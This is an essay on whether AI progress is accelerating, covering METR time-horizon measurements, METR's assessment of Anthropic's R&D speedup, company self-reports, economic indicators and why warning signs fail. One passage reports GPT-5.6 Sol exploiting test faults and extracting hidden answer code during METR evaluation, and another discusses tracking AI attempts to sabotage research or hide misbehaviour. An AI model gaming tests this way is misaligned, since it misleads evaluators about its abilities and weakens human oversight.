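There may have been no jump for the industry as a whole. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that when outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, which covers every company, Mythos Preview was roughly on trend. Anthropic had been behind on that index and may have caught up. Todd gives more weight to Anthropic's version, guessing that it contains more of the programming work that matters for AI research. The two readings are compatible, since one company can jump by reaching a level its rivals were already approaching.

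METR's time horizons might have settled the question, but its tasks were too easy to measure the model reliably. Todd expected a horizon of around 40 hours from the model's index score, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87, but the longest task in METR's set takes a person about 30 hours. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

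Todd listed four explanations for Mythos Preview's rise above the old trend: a fluke or catching up, an unusually large increase in training compute, a general skill at long tasks that would keep paying off, and AI speeding up Anthropic's own research. He found the first two most plausible. If either was right, later models should return to the old trend, whereas under the other two they should stay above it. The first result fitted his view, as Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was on the old trend.

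The evidence had shifted by November, after METR published a chart of Anthropic's models, including several unreleased ones, and put the company's pace at roughly twice that of a year before. dprkay redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data well, while a jump alone did not. dprkay did not rule out that the whole pattern was noise, because there were so few models and the error bars were so wide. Still, the best available description is a jump worth a few months of progress followed by a steeper slope, the same pattern Epoch found when reasoning models arrived.

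### What internal models change

The size of the jump also depends on when Anthropic chose to announce Mythos Preview. At the old pace, Anthropic would have reached the model's score in early August, so an announcement then would have appeared to fit the earlier trend. The model had probably been in use inside the company for some time before April, and counting from that earlier date would make the jump larger.

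People inside a company see progress in smaller steps, and sooner, than the public does, because they have early versions, failed versions and models that never come out. On METR's chart, two of Anthropic's internal models share dates with public ones and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay converts to only about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. But the public could only read about Mythos Preview, and had no model of similar ability to try.

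Steady progress inside a company can therefore look like a jump to everyone else. The opposite can also happen if a company releases weaker models at regular intervals while its best private model gets further ahead of them. Outsiders would need to see the internal scores to tell these cases apart, and they mostly can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's concern that the details could help other developers is understandable, but the redactions keep the best measurements of the curve secret.

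### When the tests become too easy

A test that models have nearly mastered can't show whether the next model is slightly better or vastly better. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly models came close to mastering METR's tasks. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In February METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra considered her forecast much too low.

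METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, the model would be barely better than its predecessor, and at the high end it would be nearly four doublings ahead. METR had increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human completion times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Long tasks are expensive to make and time, and the models were improving faster than METR could add such tasks.

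Cheating has also made time-horizon measurements less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to METR (2026), the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators detected and scored such attempts. Better statistics can't fix this problem, because evaluators have to decide what counts as success before they can measure it.

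Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

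Tests that have become too easy can make steady progress look like a plateau followed by a leap. Scores flatten as models approach the maximum, then somebody introduces a harder test and finds the leading model far ahead of where the old curve seemed to leave it. METR's new tasks have a further problem, because "no useful designs" is an all-or-nothing result, like the 20-step task. A model whose designs were nearly useful would get the same zero as one that wrote nonsense.

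### Mathematics

AI seems to have jumped furthest in mathematics. Patel, who based his forecast on this progress, describes the stages between the failed sums of 2023 and the Millennium Prize problem of autumn 2026. In 2024, by Patel's account, models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. The olympiad gold medal followed in 2025. Early in 2026 AI began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but sceptics could still reply that nobody had tried hard to solve them, or that something similar had already been published. Within months those objections no longer held, and AI had settled hundreds of important questions, including some that leading mathematicians had spent decades on.

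There was a visible advance at every stage, every year, and each made the next less surprising, so together these stages don't look like one sudden step. The mathematics index in Epoch's test of eight curves supports this. It accelerated, with a step when reasoning models arrived, but the data up to April 2026 show no sudden jump from no mathematical skill to a high level.

The number of famous open problems solved by AI stayed close to zero for decades and then rose almost vertically. This is partly because an open problem is by definition one that people have failed to solve, so an AI could go from hopeless to better than nearly every mathematician without adding to the count. Once it passes the level at which many problems have been stuck, they all come within reach at about the same time.

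Repeated attempts can also turn a modest gain in skill into a large change in results. In the 20-step task a single failure ruins the result, but a search for a proof needs only one success out of many attempts, because proofs are easy to check. Suppose an AI makes 500 independent attempts at a problem. If each has a 0.01 percent chance of success, the AI finds a proof about 5 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent it does so 39 percent of the time, and at 1 percent it almost always does. With a reliable checker and enough computing power, a model that fails 99 times in 100 would therefore solve nearly every problem of that difficulty.

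Whether mathematicians had warning therefore depended on which measure they followed. Benchmark scores had been rising for three years, but anyone who waited for AI to prove an important theorem before taking it seriously had at most a few months between the first disputable results and the solution of a Millennium Prize problem.

### Scores and useful work

In most other work, real-world results still lag behind benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. Naam converts index scores into time horizons at 80 percent reliability and gets 26.7 hours for the best models of early September. That is 133 times the horizon he finds for real research tasks inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). He adds that OpenAI's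 internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do 27 hours of a researcher's job, but he goes too far in calling the famous charts wrong. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. A 133-fold gap is within that range. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation, not something METR measured, and the tasks that staff hand to an AI may include some that nobody could complete. Naam's finding about growth matters more. If real tasks stay far behind, even a smooth benchmark curve will overstate how soon AI can take over research.

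A small study at Epoch shows how much a model's capability score can overstate its usefulness at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which have the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index.

All six models look equally bad on a chart that shows only whether a model meets an employee's standard, and earlier models presumably would too. If models keep improving, the number of tasks they do to that standard may at some point climb steeply, because they could be falling short on many tasks by similar amounts. An employer who looked only at whether work met the standard could then see AI go from unusable to competent in a year or less. Someone who gave partial credit would see the change coming, but could not say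 in advance how high the scores would have to be for the work to meet the standard.

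## Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

Models can start improving faster for ordinary reasons, such as a company buying chips more quickly or hiring more researchers, and the extra speed then lasts only as long as the extra spending. If AI is the reason, each better model should speed up the research that leads to the next, and progress should keep getting faster. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to know whether AI is doing more of the research, whether models are improving faster, and whether the first is causing the second. The last is by far the hardest to establish.

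### Which signs come first

An AI has to be able to do research tasks before a company will hand them over, and the company has to build the resulting ideas into a model before anyone can measure an improvement. The signs should therefore appear in roughly this order:

| Sign | When it should appear | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Better scores on tests of research skills | Before AI does much of the work | Anyone, once the model is public |
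| AI doing a larger share of real research | As staff hand work over | The company |
| Less computing power needed for the same ability | Once staff have tested the new ideas | The company |
| Capability scores rising more steeply | Several models later | The company, then the public |
| Faster growth in company revenue | Once products reach customers | Investors, and partly the public |
| Faster growth in national productivity | Possibly years later | Everyone |

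Most of the early signs are visible only inside the companies. Real interest rates (the cost of borrowing after inflation) have no fixed place in the table because they depend on what investors expect.

Even an AI company needs time to notice that progress has sped up. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 16 points a year on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and dprkay estimates the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year. The two trends differ by about 2 points after two months and 6 or 7 after six months. Epoch AI's margins of error for models from late 2024 and early 2025 span three to five points. A near doubling of the pace may therefore take about half a year to detect, and by then the models have made as much progress as they would have in almost a year at the old rate.

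### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

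The data included scores for models that Anthropic has never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that these were placed on the same timeline as the public models based on the date when most employees could first use a model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. The team said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast instead.

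The main published figure behind this conclusion is METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, accounts only for error in each model's score, not for uncertainty from the choice of models or the way the index spaces its scale.

Anyone building such an index has to decide how far apart to place easy and hard tasks. If they spread the hard ones too widely, recent models will seem to improve faster than they really do, because only those models have reached that part of the scale. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimates ran from 1.1, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

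The figure also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap, and METR does not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace. Including the newest internal models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimated speedup to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. The size of the speedup surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

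METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this implies that the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and that AI multiplies this by about 1.7. METR called the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. METR also thought that other factors had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, so AI may not have started it even if AI is now the main cause.

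AI mostly helped people do research and was not yet doing it for them. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

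Readers can't check that last finding, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. It also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and several intermediate measures, which made up most of the evidence METR found most informative. Full publication might not have settled the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of its conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to state exactly.

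Other factors strained METR's independence. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR kept control of its conclusions, and nothing here suggests that they are wrong, but outsiders have to take many of them on trust.

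### Chips, hiring and a late start

Computing power was the obvious rival explanation, since a larger training run usually produces a better model. But only faster growth in training compute could explain a faster pace of improvement. If Anthropic had been quadrupling its training compute every year and its models had been gaining 16 points a year, another quadrupling should have added another 16 points, not 29. METR had the internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

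Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, since they have more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and the number of chips stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If the company also doubles the number of chips, progress becomes twice as fast.

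On this account, AI caused less than half of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, attributes 44 percent to AI, 36 percent to chips and 20 percent to causes that METR had never attributed to AI. Tadepalli inferred the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing them. The split also assumes that each extra chip costs the company no more than the last. In practice, the company may have to take chips from training or from paying customers. If the cost of doing so rises quickly, the company will add fewer chips and AI's share of the acceleration will be larger.

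Part of this disagreement is about how to divide credit between AI and the extra chips. The chips would have been much less useful without AI to write the experiments, so one could reasonably credit AI with their effect too. Barlark reports that Tadepalli thinks METR may have done this. The division still matters for forecasting, because a better model makes every researcher more productive at once but does not add chips, so a speedup that depends on both will be harder to repeat.

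nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, offered a different explanation in November 2026. Epoch AI's index of the industry's best models rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterwards. OpenAI produced nearly all of that speedup. Anthropic's pace didn't change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too. Each company has therefore sped up once, at different times, and the industry as a whole has not sped up twice. Perhaps the training methods behind reasoning models simply took a year longer to pay off at Anthropic.

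This is the best of the rival explanations, and it fits METR's view that something other than AI mattered in late 2025. It explains recent months less well, because the record on Epoch's index rose by about 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which is already faster than 14 points a year. Two models are weak evidence, but further scores should help to decide between the explanations. If Anthropic was only late, its scores should rise at a steady rate from here, whereas a feedback loop should make them keep accelerating.

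Simpler causes may have contributed to the speedup. One Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration.

### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI has published the most direct measure of how much research AI can do. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates the share of research tasks assigned by staff that the company's agents complete unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

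A rise from 23 to 46 percent can matter more than it seems. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand.

- At 23 percent success, the average task takes 2.8 hours of the researcher's time, so the agent saves hardly anything.
- At 46 percent it takes 2.1 hours, and the researcher gets through such tasks about 1.4 times as fast.

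Success rates are a flawed measure because staff choose which tasks to give the agents. As staff learn what agents are good at, the rates will rise even if the agents don't improve. If staff give better agents harder work, the rates will understate the improvement. Sorting tasks by length removes only some of this bias.

OpenAI had already described its use of AI in research in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time, calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. His warning makes it a little harder to dismiss the company's figures as advertising.

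Anthropic reports that its model Claude "led" under 1 percent of the company's research work in February 2026 and over 26 percent in August. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

A forecast from two data points depends almost entirely on the curve fitted to them. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will pass half in February 2027 and reach 100 percent a year later. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, which is steepest in the middle, it could be above 90 percent by February 2027. It could also stall at 40 percent if the remaining work is the kind AI does badly. The forecast also depends on where Anthropic draws the line between leading and helping.

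*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as in the years up to 2025. The post adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a note by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, finds that if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that a researcher's total output more than doubled, though others at METR disagree.

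Their doubts are easy to understand. In one standard model, where code and other work contribute equally to output, eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If code contributes a third and half of the new lines add nothing, output rises by a factor of only 1.6. Both sets of assumptions seem defensible, so we can't tell much from the line count about how much output has grown.

Tom's Hardware reports two more figures from Anthropic's post. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run roughly three times as fast in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. These are impressive gains in work that a computer can check within minutes, where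 one would expect AI to improve first. The figures are Anthropic's own, published days after it filed to sell shares.

Such tests may not stay useful for long. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, judged that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in this judgment because models were starting to reach the highest possible scores on its most concrete tests.

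### Why staff overestimate their own speedup

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. If the figure were literally true, Greenblatt's formula would put software progress at about four times its old pace, even without extra chips for experiments.

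Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. It explains that if the claim were true, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all AI assistance in exchange for every technical employee working four times as fast on meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

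People tend to notice the part of their job that has become faster. Suppose a researcher spends 40 percent of the week writing code, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The same work now takes 64 percent of a week, so the researcher is only about 1.6 times as productive, even though writing code feels completely different. The rest of the work soon becomes the main constraint.

AI also makes some work quick enough to be worth doing for the first time. Someone who has an agent run fifty small analyses in a day can truthfully say that they would have taken two weeks by hand, even if without the agent this person would have run only the three that mattered. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR gives tentative reasons to think that even these figures may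 be too high.

People can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, as well as by how much. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who were allowed to use AI on some tasks and not on others. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. Today's agents are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured speed is still a reason for caution about self-reported speedups.

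Surveys can be badly designed too. METR (2026) reviewed the case for low risk in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic complaint was that the argument did not account for how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely.

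Repeated surveys may still be of some use, because if people exaggerate by about the same amount each year, the trend could be right even though the levels are wrong. In METR's own survey, people put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. But the 2025 figure came from memory, and people who are excited about AI now may remember the past as slower than it was.

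### Fourteen proposed measures

Better measures exist on paper. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 of them, which range from controlled experiments to figures that a finance department could look up. They recommend using several together, because each has its own weakness. These are some of the more informative ones, with ways in which they could mislead:

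| Measure | What more automation would look like | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against people working with AI | People stop adding anything to the result | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Computing power needed for a fixed ability | It falls faster each year | People may have had the ideas |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more checking | Tracking invades privacy |
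| Computing power as a share of research spending | The share rises | Chips may just cost more |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Companies may hire more because AI makes each one more useful |
| List of things AI may do without approval | It gets longer | Staff may approve everything without looking |

More than one measure is needed, because someone looking only at the number of researchers would conclude that nothing was being automated. Leading companies have been expanding their research staff quickly even as AI takes over more of the work. The amount of AI those researchers use suggests that automation is happening. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The company's real cost is probably lower, but use on that scale would be hard to explain if AI were only a minor convenience.

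About half of the proposal concerns what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They suggest recording how many defects are found in AI-written work after human review, how often AI systems try to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour, and how much AI contributes to major decisions such as which models to train. An increase in both defects and AI's role in such decisions would be much more worrying than an increase in either alone.

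They also want to know whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as research into new abilities. Safety may benefit less, because its results are harder to measure. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is unfortunate because the split is one of the easier measures to collect.

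Many of these figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals, and that outside researchers could estimate headcount and computing use from public sources. However, an industry-wide total might barely change even if one company began advancing much faster than the rest.

### Economic tests for a singularity

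William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) works out what publicly available economic statistics should show if a singularity is approaching. In his model, growth keeps accelerating if computers and software can replace labour easily enough, because machines, unlike workers, can multiply without limit. Companies should use more and more computers and software, the owners of capital should receive a growing share of national income, and productivity and wages should grow faster and faster.

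Nordhaus ran seven tests of this kind on American data from before the current AI boom. Five went against an approaching singularity. The two that supported it concerned the growing importance of capital, and those trends were so slow that he estimated the singularity was about a century away.

In his model, the division of income should give earlier warning than economic growth does. An input's contribution to economic growth is roughly its own growth rate times its share of income. If AI earns 1 percent of national income and grows by 50 percent a year, it adds half a percentage point to growth, which is easy to miss. At 10 percent of income, the same growth rate adds five points, which would be obvious.

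These tests give mixed results in late 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had grown 2.1 percent in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years and no sign of an explosion. Labor's share of income has fallen, as Nordhaus's model predicts. According to the International Business Times in December 2026, pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Other factors, such as union strength and the profits of a few large firms, also affect that share, so AI may have had little to do with the decline so far.

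Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, and Axios attributed an upward revision partly to investment in AI. But a new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive. Growth from this investment shows that investors expect a lot from AI, but it is much weaker evidence of what AI is doing now.

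### Interest rates and revenue

Real interest rates are a purer measure of expectations. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years or expect AI to kill them. Savers would demand higher returns in either case, so long-term rates should rise well before the event. In the standard formula, with typical values, each additional percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by about one point. If investors were confident of 20 percent growth, real rates would be around 20 percent.

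Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about minus 1 percent in 2021 and about 2 percent in 2025. Central banks and government borrowing are enough to explain that rise, and the yields were still far too low for many investors to have been counting on explosive growth. This is evidence about AI only to the extent that bond traders know something about it. They can't see the internal data that METR saw, and many specialists underestimated the acceleration this year. Someone who knows better can't easily correct the market either, because profiting from its mistake could take years and enormous sums of money.

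Company revenue follows AI more closely. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose.

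In a hypothetical example of this effect, one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The total would show a real acceleration only if Anthropic kept growing tenfold after becoming most of the industry, or if individual companies started to grow faster.

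Sales and the automation of research can evidently move at different speeds, as seems to have happened at OpenAI. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly. Either way, its agents' success rate on research tasks had doubled between March and October.

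### Why quiet statistics don't settle it

AI would speed up its own development mainly through the work of a few thousand researchers at a few companies. Suppose that 10,000 people do this research in the United States, that each produces ten times as much as the average worker, and that AI doubles their output. In a workforce of about 160 million, this would raise national output by roughly 0.06 percent. Statisticians could not detect such a small change in the productivity figures, even though it might mean that AI was improving twice as fast.

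Any wider effect on output would come late, for the reasons Kokotajlo gave. The government also publishes its figures weeks after each quarter ends and revises them later.

The lack of unusual growth in national productivity is evidence against the claim that AI has already replaced a large part of ordinary work. Productivity figures also bear on the disagreement between Christiano and Kokotajlo about whether economic growth would give warning of superintelligence. If AI takes over most AI research in 2027 while national productivity still grows by about 2 percent a year, that will be strong evidence for Kokotajlo's view that economic output is one of the last places where AI's effects would appear.

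## When a sign counts as a warning

An early sign of faster AI progress does not automatically warn anybody. Anthropic's internal scores moved long before national statistics could, but hardly anyone outside the company could see them, and people who have seen some of them disagree about what they mean. A sign works as a warning if it meets four conditions:

- It comes before the harm.
- It reaches people who can do something about the harm.
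- They read it as a sign of danger.
- It makes action acceptable, so that whoever acts first doesn't look foolish or lose out.

Warnings have failed at each of these points. Most of the world learned that nuclear weapons existed from news of the bombing of Hiroshima, too late for the people who lived there. In December 2004, scientists at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii detected the earthquake off Sumatra within minutes but underestimated its size. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and Thailand, but the Indian Ocean had no warning system, and the scientists had no way to reach people on the beaches.

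A warning can reach people who are able to act on it and still not change their decision, as happened with the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the eve of the launch in January 1986, engineers told their managers and NASA that cold weather might stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working. But earlier shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals, and the damage had come to seem normal. The managers were also under pressure to keep to the schedule, and they approved the launch, which killed all seven crew members.

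### The smoke-filled room

Bibb Latané and John Darley ran the best-known experiment on the last two conditions, described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room, then let smoke in through a wall vent and waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

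| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 times (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 times (10%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 times (38%) |

If three students each had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, and ignored one another, at least one would report it in about 98 percent of groups. In fact, someone reported it in 38 percent of groups, so being with others made the students much less likely to act. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is large.

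The usual explanation is that people who are unsure whether something is an emergency try to look calm while they check how others are reacting. Because everyone does this, each person sees a room full of calm people. Students who hadn't reported the smoke later told the researchers they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested "truth gas". They may have been making excuses, but if they meant it, the others' calm had changed their beliefs about the smoke as well as their willingness to act.

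### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that AI would never produce a sign that frees people from this paralysis. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. In his view, fire alarms work mainly by giving people permission to leave. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, yet people sit through the smoke and walk out when they hear the alarm. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. This suggests that a sign can meet the fourth condition while barely meeting the third.

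A fire alarm for AGI would have to make it obvious to nearly everyone at once that AGI was close. Yudkowsky doubted that even the experts would know it was close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. The people who determine when a technology arrives are those who know most about it, so everyone else has even less basis for predicting when it will come.

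Yudkowsky also thought that confident predictions about AI had little basis. At a conference where a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One was emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was scoring 80 or 90 percent on a test of common-sense reasoning, where the best result at the time was between 50 and 60 percent. Within months, a new system scored about 70 percent on that test.

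He also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Those asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a median answer of 44 years. Those asked about every *occupation* gave 121 years, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, and a commenter on the essay suggested that part of the gap may have come from their placing each harder job later than the last. Even so, forecasts that can shift by 77 years depending on how the question is asked are of little use as a warning.

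His best argument is that AI's achievements are a biased sample. People don't know in advance which tasks require general intelligence, and the impressive tasks that AI masters first are usually ones whose difficulty people had overestimated. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about chess than about how close AGI was. After any later achievement, a sceptic can say that this task, too, was easier than it looked, and will sometimes be right.

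Much of this has held up. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including playing chess and Go, passing for human in conversation, creating art and driving cars. AI has since achieved all of these, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. Its gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 didn't settle whether AGI was near either.

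The social part of his prediction has held up less well. He expected people to feel able to say that AGI might be ten years away only very shortly before the end, when the signs had become blatant. Prominent researchers have said so openly since at least 2023. This means either that the end is very near or that embarrassment deters people less than he thought.

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, as arguing that people can either act without an alarm or wait for one, and that those who wait will at best act too late to help much.

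### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck* (2021). She agreed that fear of embarrassment can stop a group from acting but doubted that alarms are the usual remedy. People often ignore real fire alarms and deal with most serious risks without one. Evidence builds up, a few people speak, and others find it easier to join them. On this view, the lack of a fire alarm for AI matters less than whether people find other ways to break the silence, such as saying plainly what they think the risk is.

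Grace seems right about this, but a process in which people wait for one another is hard to predict. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. All 100 riot. If someone who needs two others takes the place of the person who needed one, only one person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

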